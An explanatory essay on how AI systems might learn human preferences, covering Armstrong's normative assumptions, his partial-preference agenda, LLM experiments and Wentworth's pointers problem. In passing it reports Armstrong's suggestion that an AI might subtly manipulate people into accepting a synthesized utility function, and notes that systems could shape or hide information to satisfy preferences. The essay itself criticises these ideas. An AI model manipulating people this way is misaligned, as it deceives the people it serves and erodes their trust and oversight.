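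Armstrong compares three ways a seller might change what a buyer will pay. The seller can mention a random number, compliment or insult the buyer privately, or do so while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the buyer's reaction a bias when the cause is a random number, perfectly rational when the insult is public, and something in between when the insult is private. The change in price could be the same in all three cases, but they differ in whether people think the cause should matter. Most people think that dignity and reputation should matter and random numbers shouldn't. Armstrong concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter. A designer who labels anchoring as a bias gives the system a small piece of that theory.

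Such a label can exclude a genuine preference. A commenter pointed out that someone who pays for one swap after another, like the stamp collector, may enjoy swapping. Nearly everyone would think this unlikely, but they would be relying on what they know about human psychology.

For Mara, we might label a craving set off by the sight of cigarettes as a bias. That would rule out the hypothesis that she is a contented smoker if such a craving drives her. But people who like cigarettes also feel a pull when they see them, just as people who like bread feel one outside a bakery, so the label could misclassify an ordinary pleasure as a bias.

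### Regret and anger carry information

In *Normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong works through the assumption that people's regret reveals what they wanted. Somebody receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a probability of one half. If she gets the sword she says she is happy with her gift, and if she gets the phone she says she is unhappy. In a slightly simplified form of his notation, let

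- α be how much more she values the sword than the phone,
- u be how much more rewarding it is for her to say "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword,
- v be the same quantity after getting the phone.

Her words imply that u ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 if she always takes the best action, and that u ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0 if she always takes the worst. Neither case restricts α, because she didn't choose the gift and her words may be just noises she likes or dislikes making. If the observer also assumes that her regret is accurate, α must be positive in both cases, which means she wanted the sword.

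The assumption establishes what she wanted, but not that she is rational. She could still want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at lying. Armstrong therefore gives her a chance to influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, a planner that always takes the best action explains both. The failed-liar explanation requires a planner that is good at getting things but bad at talking about them, which takes longer to describe. With enough such cases, simplicity favours the rational planner, which it could not do before the observer made an assumption about regret.

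But people sometimes fake regret or hide it. Someone who has just unwrapped a phone from a beloved but formal relative will probably say she is delighted, even if she isn't. The designer has to list such exceptions, and the longer the list, the less simplicity can help. A commenter imagines a person who regrets every choice, so her regret is no evidence of what she wanted. Armstrong also warns against relying on this assumption alone, since the result might be a system that only minimises regret. Such a system could succeed by preventing people from learning what they missed.

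One of Armstrong's constraints is that red faces and shouting indicate anger. This rules out interpreting a driver who shouts at a parking ticket as pleased to get it. But it would lead a model to misinterpret a football supporter who enjoyed an afternoon of shouting at the referee.

### Speech and action mostly agree

Rohin Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, suggests assuming that what people say and what they do mostly reflect the same preferences, with rules for cases where they don't. This would rule out a person who fails at everything she attempts, because she would consistently say she prefers tea and yet drink coffee.

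Sammy Martin, a commenter on Armstrong's work, thinks the disagreements are useful too. People often approve of one thing and do another. For example, they tend to favour patience when they describe what they want but act less patiently. If the same preferences lie behind approval and action, any difference must come from bias. Mara approves of stopping but keeps buying, so by this reasoning bias is distorting her words or her actions. Martin expects approval to be less biased than action and accepts that a designer would still need some labels, though perhaps fewer.

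Words and actions can also agree and both mislead. *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* (2022), also by Armstrong, describes an alien who believes that people are most sincere when they speak publicly and with strong emotion. She sees people praise the powerful in public, obey them, and mock them in private. The praise matches the obedience, so she takes it as genuine and the mockery as a social ritual. If somebody takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she gives this no weight because it is calm and private. One commenter disputed that explanation too, saying that private, calm speech was no closer to what people really valued, and that people sometimes use excitement to say things they would otherwise hold back.

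Armstrong expects the different kinds of evidence to conflict in extreme and unfamiliar situations. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, he warns that people's choices, statements and regrets might then all suggest different values. He thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of them to follow, because none would still be a reliable sign of what people value.

### The four readings of Mara again

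Suppose Mara tells a friend she wants to stop smoking. Around noon on days when she has bought cigarettes, she says she wishes she hadn't, and on other days she says she is glad she hasn't. The table shows which of the four readings fit each constraint.

| Constraint | Contented smoker | Struggling quitter | No preferences | Self-saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences affect actions | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
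| Preferences change slowly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Mara buys because of a craving, which is a bias | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Regret is accurate | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Speech and action mostly agree | Fits if she misleads people only about smoking | Fits if smoking is an exception | Doesn't fit | Fits only if she sabotages nothing but her smoking |

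If Mara has no preferences, changing her scores would not change what she does. The speed constraint excludes none of the four readings, because they all give her scores that stay the same for months. Even the contented smoker's dislike of smoking with a sore throat is a permanent preference, though it applies only when her throat is sore. The regret constraint excludes the self-saboteur because she would want a cigarette after a night of coughing and be sorry she hadn't bought one, whereas Mara says she is glad she hadn't.

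Whether Mara counts as a struggling quitter or a contented smoker depends only on how we label her craving and whether we trust her regret. Labeling the craving comes close to assuming the answer. Trust in regret is a better basis because a designer can adopt it after looking at other people and other choices, before deciding anything about Mara. But if she expresses regret only in front of colleagues who don't smoke, she may be embarrassed rather than sorry, and could be a contented smoker after all.

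### The optimistic scenario

The number of constraints a system would need depends on how cleanly preferences separate from everything else. Armstrong (2020) describes two possibilities in a companion essay also called *Learning human preferences*.

In the optimistic scenario, designers need to supply only a few labels, for example that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. These labels contain little information, but they let the system use what people have written about each other in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without them, the system would treat a paper on addiction as just more human behaviour, which it could explain by assuming that its authors write whatever serves their purposes. Once the system has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can use the paper as a source of information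 about preferences.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), Armstrong suggests that it might then be enough to give one instruction to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A commenter asked whether Armstrong, who already understands human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions that way. Armstrong said no, but thought the result would be closer than other approaches could get, and that someone might refine it until it was correct.

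de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives another reason for optimism. People care about far more than their actions can show, but he argues that their values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some values from others. If Mara wants to run a marathon, for example, she probably also wants healthy lungs. This would make each correctly identified preference more useful, although a mistaken one could spread in the same way.

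### The pessimistic scenario

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that no small set of examples can separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring has nearly the same form as a taste, since offering more after hearing a high number is formally like wanting ice cream more on a hot day. Hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem unlike anchoring and unlike each other. If some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, a handful of examples of each won't teach a system the general difference. The brain also reuses its machinery, as when the moral concern with purity draws on the emotion of disgust.

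A system in this position would learn categories that fit the labelled examples but fail on unfamiliar ones. Designers could correct each mistake, but the next unfamiliar case would produce another. Human writing wouldn't help much, because people write for readers who already understand people. Armstrong's example is Herodotus's remark that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn anything about human preferences from it, a reader has to consider whether Herodotus really wrote it, what he had lived through, and what people generally want, which is what the system was supposed to learn from such texts.

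Greater intelligence would not solve the problem, just as even an ideal learner would learn the wrong categories from wrongly labelled pictures. People's skill at reading each other does not show that the task is easy either, because the part of the brain that does the reading may be as entangled with the rest as preferences are. In the discussion of his alien essay, Armstrong says that access to the brain would probably reduce the number of labels needed, because a designer could point to a pleasure centre and label it, but that some labels would still be necessary.

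### Do language models read people as people do?

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people write about each other, so their output offers some evidence about which scenario is true. Armstrong's first trial came from an objection by Stuart Russell, who found it ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose a game he won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that he had tried and failed to lose to his own young daughter. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* describes giving GPT-3 the same weak queen move in two settings. Its output was that Kasparov wanted to beat Deep Blue, but that against his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her.

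Armstrong concluded that language models have absorbed the missing assumptions from human text. He added that a system would still have to connect the words to the right things in the world, and extend words like "flourishing" to new situations as people would. A commenter got the same sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. Training on text alone may therefore not be enough for a model to apply these assumptions reliably.

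Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) later tested this ability more systematically in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They asked models to infer what a person liked from which of several sets of objects the person had chosen. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. The researchers also asked models to predict people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices.

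People also assume that others are more rational than they really are, which may be why the models' inferences match human ones so well. This gives the optimistic scenario some support, because the models have learned to interpret choices as humans do. But the assumption leads both models and people to mistake some errors for preferences.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model applies one understanding of people across different settings, using two tasks with the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away, each of which may hold apples or oranges. In the other, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, each of which may be action or romance. GPT-4o's inferences about what the character believed were similar across the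 tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about what he liked had a correlation of only 0.18. A sensible reader's answers could also differ somewhat, since a long wait may put people off more than a short walk, but that difference seems too small to explain such a low correlation. The result is what the pessimistic scenario predicts for a category that holds only near its examples.

Models can also infer preferences without evidence for them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 that two currencies had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would rather have more money, so these choices don't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency. GPT-4o still concluded in every response that they do. However, the prompt had said before listing the choices that people tend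 to treat the currencies differently, which makes the inference more reasonable than it seems.

Their other experiments bear on whether psychology papers can teach a system which behaviours are biases. They gave the models research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and then offered them gambles. Without a paper, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion, it weighed them 1.79 times as heavily, even though the paper described loss aversion as a bias. But the researchers had told the models to answer using only the text provided, so the models may have been following instructions. Copying a bias also doesn't show that a model mistakes it for a preference.

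Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If she would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, then $100 should be just enough to make her accept the $200 flight instead. The models' answers often violated this kind of rule by large amounts, so no single utility function could reproduce them. This is a problem for anyone using such answers as scores. It is weaker evidence that the models misread people, because people's own prices can be inconsistent too, as in the coffee mug example.

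These results support the optimistic scenario where preference and behaviour mostly coincide, as in choosing among sets of objects. They give less support to the idea that a model can tell a preference from a mistake, as Mara's case requires. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is several generations old, so newer models may do better. But even a model that matched human judgements perfectly could share the human tendency to see people's actions as more rational than they are.

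### Preference as an onlooker's interpretation

Whether that tendency would count as a failure depends on what the labels refer to. A commenter on Armstrong's essay about the three levels suggested that no part of an agent may correspond to its preferences. The algorithm may contain only some quantities a, b, c and d, while

preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

and only onlookers compute the function f. In that case, there is no module to find. Adding one wouldn't help either, since a programmer could make the algorithm calculate f and then delete the result, which would give it a part that deserved the label but made no difference to anything.

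A quantity can be a fact even if only observers calculate it. The average height of a class isn't a property of any one pupil, but the pupils' heights determine it. However, observers of an agent also have to choose which function to calculate, and the agent doesn't determine that choice. Armstrong, who regards preferences as interpretations, thinks one of these functions may turn out to be natural once people have worked out what they mean by "preference".

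Many philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are matters of interpretation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's version, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. By this definition Mara is a contented smoker, because that interpretation treats her as rational and correctly predicts what she does every morning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating things as rational agents in order to predict them, but in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong wants to know what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences. An interpretation can predict someone's actions perfectly and still be useless for that purpose.

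If Armstrong's essay on regret is right, the constraints are part of the definition of what Mara wants, not clues to a hidden fact about her. The test of a constraint is whether people judge the resulting definition to be good. The objection doesn't defeat his proposal, but he concedes that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in human values very differently. A designer would then have to decide whose judgement counts when Mara's friends think she wants to stop and her doctor thinks she doesn't.

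One commenter on the alien essay objected to this conclusion, arguing that people know their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of a person's brain must contain them. After an exchange with Armstrong, the commenter accepted that somebody would still have to specify which part of the simulation counts as having a preference. But an agent also interprets her own behavior, and that interpretation is inside her. Mara has her own picture of what she is doing when she walks past the shop, and of what would be better, and an observer who could read her whole algorithm could look for that picture there.

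## Locating preferences in a person's mental models

People often imagine a small piece of the world and judge one version of it better than another. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda defines a preference as a judgement of this kind. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he describes someone who imagines going to the cinema with a friend and going without the friend, and likes the first idea better. By his definition that judgement is a preference, whether or not she ever invites the friend. He calls it a partial preference because it is only one of many she has, and because the model behind it leaves out nearly everything else in the universe. The rest of the agenda is a method for finding these judgements and combining them into one utility function for each person.

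### Partial preferences

*Partial preferences and models*, a short essay written for the agenda, divides the facts about a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which she isn't. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every background z

Someone deciding whether to walk or run home may think about how tired she is and whether a friend is waiting. Sweden's GDP and the number of malaria deaths are in the background, and she can be badly wrong about both without its affecting her preference. But "every z" covers only backgrounds within a normal range, since she might well change her pace if malaria had just killed almost everybody.

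The definition explains how Mara can prefer both smoking and not smoking. Outside the shop, she may compare a calm half-hour with a cigarette to the same half-hour without one, with her lungs in the background. In the evening, she may compare healthy lungs with damaged ones, with the calm half-hour in the background. Each judgement is clear within its own model, and she may never have considered the two together.

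Armstrong later found that the definition could not express "the more people smile, the better", because it compares only two foreground values. The version in *Toy model piece 4: partial preferences re-re-visited* uses a function l that takes a world and returns the same world with one thing changed for the worse. The preference is that x is better than l(x) for every x in some set of worlds. If l adds a cigarette to Mara's day, applying it repeatedly gives a chain of worlds in which she smokes zero cigarettes, one, two and so on. In a chain of m worlds, two worlds n steps apart differ in utility by n/(m − 1). If the chain runs from zero to ten cigarettes, m is 11 and each cigarette lowers utility by 0.1. If a chain loops back to where it started, all the worlds in it get the same utility.

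Each partial preference also has a weight. *One-step hypothetical preferences* represents a judgement as a number that is positive if the first situation is better and negative if the second is. The size of the number is the weight, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. In his later essays, the weight measures both how much better one situation is and how much the person cares about getting it. He thinks these two usually go together in people.

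### Why the theorem does not apply

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, and two people can behave identically while imagining different things. The contented smoker pictures an ordinary morning with a cigarette as better than one without. The struggling quitter pictures it as worse and buys anyway. The woman with no preferences makes no such comparison. The self-saboteur would picture a cigarette as better only after a night of coughing, and then she doesn't buy one. An observer who could see these judgements could tell all four apart. He could also tell when Mara was lying, because her words would differ from what she was imagining.

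Even with access to Mara's brain, an observer would need the definition to identify her preferences, because the parts of an algorithm can be labelled in many ways. Armstrong acknowledges that he is choosing to call these judgements preferences and that nothing compels anyone to agree. Under his definition, someone who behaved exactly as Mara does but never compared imagined situations would have no preferences, a consequence some philosophers would dislike.

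The definition also includes some doubtful cases. A fear of flying involves a judgement that being on the plane is worse, so it counts as a preference even if the traveller wishes she didn't have it. A fear of touching fire also counts, and hardly anyone wants to lose that one. Armstrong's method treats the two differently only in its later stages.

### One-step hypotheticals

A person has very few of her preferences in mind at any moment. While Armstrong was writing his essay, he was not thinking about his taste in music, though he could have immediately answered a question about it. If only active judgements counted, Mara would have almost no preferences while doing her accounts.

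Armstrong therefore includes the judgements she would make in response to a one-step hypothetical, which is a brief prompt such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. She only has to think about the prompt, not answer it. The method covers every prompt she could meet during, say, a week, and includes which model she would use and what she would judge within it if that prompt came first. Nobody could try all these prompts on her, because there are far too many and the first would already change her slightly, so a system would have to estimate her reactions from other evidence.

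The prompts have to be short because people can be talked into endorsing almost anything. If a friend asks Mara whether she is glad she smoked this morning, she can answer from a model she already has. After three hours of skilled conversation about death, her answer might reflect the conversation more than that model. A system scored on satisfying the same preferences it is learning could also raise its score by asking questions that create easily satisfied preferences. Armstrong also has to account for someone who sincerely wants to believe any long theory that convinces her, because if the method honoured that wish without limit, long persuasion would count after all.

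A commenter asked whether these prompts reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose. Armstrong answered that they do "a bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict each other depending on wording and timing, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. Short prompts therefore make people less likely to form preferences while answering, but do not rule it out. For example, "Do you want lungs like your father's?" and "Do you fancy ten minutes outside?" are equally short, but would bring different mental models to Mara's mind.

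In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong asks whether ten firefighters should save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, given a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. One person thinks at once that no object is worth a life, which is a single partial preference. Another thinks for longer, considering the relic's history, the millions who might enjoy it, the ages of the firefighters and the risks they accepted when they took the job. Armstrong treats this second person's verdict as the product of many partial preferences and of views about how to combine them, not as a partial preference itself.

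### Connecting mental symbols to the world

Before a system can act on Mara's judgement that healthy lungs are better, it has to know which activity in her brain stands for lungs. Philosophers call the question of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* proposes a practical test, which is whether an internal variable X predicts an external variable x. One measure of this is their mutual information,

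I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X)

where H(x) is the uncertainty about x, in bits, and H(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose there is a cigarette in front of Mara half the time. If some pattern in her brain is active at exactly those times, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the pattern is wrong a tenth of the time, whether or not a cigarette is there, it falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the pattern is no better than a coin flip, it is zero. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of a pattern that somebody has labelled "hunger" but that only occurs during sex. The label is wrong, because the pattern doesn't predict eating.

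The result depends on the environments where one runs the test. If a network is trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs, its output stands for "cat" and "black" equally well, and one can tell which it tracks only by testing it on a white cat or a black dog. Similarly, if every cigarette Mara smokes at work comes with ten minutes of company, a pattern that predicts one also predicts the other. A system could then record a preference for cigarettes when she wants company. To distinguish the two, it would need to know how she would react to having one without the other.

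Armstrong calls the ideas that normally go together with a concept its web of connotations, and he uses this web when the concept itself stops being clear. For example, people who prefer "natural" products usually assume that such products are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier than "natural" to apply to a new kind of product.

Correlations are also easy to manufacture. Someone could list every state a waterfall near Mara's house was in while a certain pattern in her brain was active, then define x as "the waterfall is in one of the listed states". The pattern would correlate perfectly with x, but only because the definition is absurdly long. Armstrong proposes penalising complicated definitions and using external concepts that make sense without reference to the brain.

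A superintelligent system with access to everything that reaches Mara's senses could calculate a room's temperature far more accurately than she can feel it. A search for the internal variable that best predicts temperature would select that calculation, though it plays no part in her thinking. Correlation is therefore useful for checking a link that someone has proposed for other reasons, but maximising it is a bad way to find one.

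*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes a related problem for systems trained to predict. Human values appear only at a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, but accurate prediction favours lower levels. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might be content to become a cyborg, but a system that had recorded her wish as a preference about the state of particular organs would try to prevent it. Today's evidence would not expose the mistake, because the two descriptions of her wish agree as long as nobody can replace an organ with a machine.

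### From many judgements to one function

Armstrong aims for a utility function because he expects other kinds of preference to be unstable. If someone has circular preferences, like the stamp collector, what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers and on when she notices the circle. He thinks people who gain more control over their own minds will tend to remove such circles anyway, and that it is better to do so deliberately than to leave the outcome to chance.

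Armstrong's method first uses machine learning to group similar partial preferences. For example, a judgement about seeing a particular film with a particular friend belongs with other judgements about films and about friends. The method then generalises each group into a comparison of all possible worlds, but only in the respect the original judgements were about. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft, which would not rank cities by their restaurants.

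Next, the method puts all the generalised preferences on a common scale by scoring the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. Armstrong regards this scale as acceptable, though he has not found one with all the properties he would like. Finally, the method multiplies each preference by its weight and adds them up. The result tends to be a compromise, because preferences are rarely exact opposites. For instance, an altruist with violent urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

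Armstrong makes an exception for preferences about what sort of person to be, such as wanting to believe only what is true. He considers these more fragile, and combines them using a smoothed minimum. The result depends mostly on the least satisfied preference, so a large gain in one cannot easily make up for the loss of another.

The method also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the method records her wishes to be happy and respected. If she is wrong about the effects of dating that person, a system following the resulting utility function would steer her away. The method does not correct her values, so a bigot's utility function would still include bigoted preferences.

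People's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, then adjust the weights. These are also judgements inside mental models, as when Mara imagines having a weaker craving and thinks that would be better. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, a meta-preference moves the weights of the preferences it concerns by as much as its own weight, and no weight can go below zero. Under Frankfurt's test, a wish about a desire automatically overrides the desire, but in this model a vague wish to be more consistent need not overrule a strong love for somebody.

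### Mara's two preferences

Suppose Mara chooses each morning between a cigarette, nicotine gum and nothing. She has two partial preferences, one for calm with a weight of 6 and one for health with a weight of 4. For health, a cigarette scores 0, gum 8 and nothing 10. These scores average 6, so subtracting 6 and dividing by 4 puts them on the common scale. Mara also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 5, that her craving for calm should count for less, which reduces the weight on calm from 6 to 1.

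| | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Health | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total with weights of 6 and 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Total with weights of 1 and 4 | −5 | 2 | 3 |

Without the meta-preference, gum wins as a compromise, even though it is not the best option for either calm or health. With the meta-preference at a weight of 5, nothing wins, but at a weight of 3, gum would still win. The result therefore depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure precisely.

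Armstrong expects this sensitivity and doesn't think it matters much. Someone divided about equally between two moral theories might give them weights of 45 and 55 or 55 and 45, and a powerful AI could create very different futures from the two mixtures. But he argues that if an even split is acceptable from her present point of view, both of these mixtures should be too. That is plausible when the choice is between gum and nothing. It is less comforting if the uncertainty extends to a weight above 8 for calm with no meta-preference, because the cigarette then ranks first.

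### Repairing the sum

Armstrong found that simple addition counts some preferences twice. Suppose Mara judges no cigarettes better than one, one better than two, and none better than two, each with a weight of 1. The third judgement only repeats what the others imply, yet adding it widens the gap between none and two. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* instead looks for the utility function U that fits all the judgements as closely as possible. For judgements that each rank one outcome H above another outcome G with weight w, it minimises

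Σ w · (w − [U(H) − U(G)])²

In Mara's case, the gap is 2/3 for each cigarette, so the gap between none and two is 4/3. This total is a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by the first two judgements and the gap of 1 in the third.

The method still needs comparisons that connect different parts of a person's life. A commenter on *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* imagines someone with two partial preferences. When everyone's basic needs are met, she prefers more social connection, and when she is in extreme poverty, she prefers to live in a country with a good safety net. Nothing links the two sets of worlds, so the method gives them the same average utility, as if extreme poverty were no worse than having basic needs met. Armstrong had the same problem in his toy model, in which a robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot had no preference between an egg on the conveyor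 belt and an egg elsewhere, and some positions on the belt got a positive score for no good reason. Asking the person in the commenter's example whether she would rather be poor would fix the problem there, but this only works where she has a judgement to give.

### Concepts that outrun experience

One commenter on the agenda values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Generalising that preference to all possible worlds requires a way to tell, and the commenter doubts that standard machine learning could find one. People extend such concepts by doing philosophy, so an AI might have to learn to do philosophy too.

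Armstrong replied that this was a problem of symbol grounding, not generalisation, and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. The problem is no easier when treated as symbol grounding. Correlation can connect "conscious" to the people and animals Mara has met, but because all of them have brains, are alive and move about, it cannot show which of these features matters in a system that has only some of them. For the same reason, a model trained only on pictures of black cats cannot separate "cat" from "black".

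In the comments on *A theory of human values*, a critic asked about somebody like the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. Armstrong replied that a system could simulate MacAskill until MacAskill was satisfied, but that Armstrong's own method would more likely produce something MacAskill found understandable and a bit ad hoc. Armstrong says he is aiming for an adequate synthesis because he doesn't think an ideal one exists.

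His other answer is to avoid situations where concepts break down. He imagines people bred to be slaves who strongly want to be slaves but do not enjoy it. Most objections to slavery assume coercion, and most people enjoy roughly what they want, so familiar judgements conflict in this case. Armstrong thinks such situations are more likely to hide a great loss than a great gain, so he gives preferences about them less weight. He does not object to radical technology itself, and considers the world of Star Trek entirely familiar because its stories rely on ordinary human concepts. This caution would protect people from some bad extrapolations, but it does not specify what they prefer in the cases it avoids.

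By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong placed extending concepts at "the very center" of making AI safe. He says there that a car in a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change in how one describes the world, it may be really unclear how to extend the concept.

### Found or constructed?

Another commenter argued that the finished utility function belongs to the AI's model of a person, not to the person herself, because a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description. On this view, once designers have chosen the description and the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. The commenter found this liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed and said this was one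 reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning it.

The agreement is about the whole function, but the pieces are different. Once we accept the definition, whether Mara judged a cigarette to be better this morning is a fact about her brain, and a system can get it wrong. No such fact determines whether to scale her preferences by their average or use a smoothed minimum. Armstrong compares his choices to starting a racing car design with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting an AI change the rest.

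A commenter on the essay about hypotheticals doubts that there are even pieces of preferences to find, and thinks "preference" is only a name for a pattern in what someone does. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong says that the concepts in people's heads correspond to something. His idea of a cinema has no sharp boundary, but a dark room with a projector fits it much better than an empty stretch of the Sahara. The example shows that a vague concept can have definite content, but it does not rule out Armstrong's own pessimistic scenario, in which preferences are entangled with everything else in the brain.

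Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic, and their objection applies here too. Partial preferences keep more information than a ranking, because a model in which Mara finds something embarrassing contains her idea of embarrassment. But the method loses most of that content when it reduces each judgement to a number.

*Some Comments* makes a more practical criticism, that most of the agenda is designed by hand. Image recognition researchers long tried to build in human ideas about what to look for, then did better with larger models and more computing power. Armstrong replies that those researchers could check whether a label was right. With preferences, he argues, there is no ideal outcome to compare with, so data cannot show whether a method has oversimplified what someone prefers. This explains why computing power may not be enough, but it also means that data cannot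 confirm that his own choices are good.

Armstrong expects that if an AI told people "this is what you really prefer", nearly all of them would say no, whatever function it had produced, because they dislike having their values handed to them. Asking them would therefore be a poor check on the function. He suggests involving people in its construction, and adds that if the function seemed safe, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A commenter objected that anyone who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. Manipulating people also fits poorly with the rest of the method, which keeps its questions short to avoid changing what people want.

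### Could the result license a disaster?

A set of reasonable preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth might combine into a function that recommends killing everyone. Armstrong's first defence is that the method includes all of a person's preferences, and nearly everyone has a strong preference against killing everyone. Similarly, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that this would violate most people's preferences, so he argues that a very intelligent AI would see it too.

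A commenter pointed out that if designers work out the function before giving it to the AI, the AI's intelligence cannot improve the function. Armstrong explained that the argument was about approximation. If the ideal version of the procedure correctly defines what people want, then an AI that can only estimate its result should still avoid obviously bad outcomes. The argument does not show whether the ideal version is correct, which he said needed more research.

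Adding preferences together is risky because a large enough gain in one respect can outweigh a total loss in another. Armstrong notes that most people would be appalled by a totalitarian takeover or universal poverty, even if longer lives or some other benefit made up for it in the sum. Refusing that trade is itself a preference, but a weighted sum represents it only if the weights or the method of combining preferences reflect it.

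Meta-preferences can also gradually lead to a terrible outcome. In one of Armstrong's stories, a version of himself wants to be more compassionate, and each new version wants the same. He comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes humanity because people damage mountains. Each step follows from the wishes of the person who takes it, which is why Armstrong distrusts methods that keep revising preferences until they agree with each other. He wants the result to stay close to the person's original preferences.

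*Some Comments* warns that it would often be disastrous for a system to act on what people say about how to reason. When a critic made a similar point about people with terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong answered that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. Somebody has to decide which cases those are without relying on the person's own meta-preferences.

Armstrong therefore keeps some checks outside the function. Designers could test the method in toy worlds, write down a few outcomes that it must never recommend, or have a final judge review the result. Such checks draw on the designers' preferences as well as the subject's, and he thinks designers should at least notice when they are overruling the subject. He gave the agenda a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful to other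 methods.

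## Preferences about things people cannot observe

Suppose Armstrong's method works, and a system correctly finds that Mara prefers healthy lungs to damaged ones. Her preference is about the actual state of her lungs, but the system could still take it to be about how healthy they seem. Mara has never seen her lungs, so she judges them by her cough and by what her doctor tells her. A system that made this mistake would count a strong cough syrup as a success because it quietened her cough, even though it did nothing for her lungs.

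### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most human values are about things people cannot observe. In his opening example, an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks the two worlds about equally, though she would much prefer the one without the genocide.

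Wentworth's first premise is that people care about the world itself, including parts of it they will never see. For example, most people want strangers to be happy, even though they will never find out whether most strangers are. Seeing more pictures of strangers would not always help them find out, because a real smile and a fixed grin can look the same.

The second premise is that people care about latent variables, quantities they infer and never observe directly. Even trees and cars are latent variables, since people infer them from the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth models a person as choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the latent variables in her picture of the world. She cares about u(X), but her choices depend only on her estimate of it. If she hopes that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, she may never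 learn whether they did, even though her utility depends on it.

She doesn't even need to estimate everything she cares about. If her utility is a sum, u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + u₃(X₃) + …, and a decision affects only X₃, she can compare her options by u₃ alone. So she can value the happiness of people she has never thought about. Her choices can't show how much she values it, because they don't affect those people.

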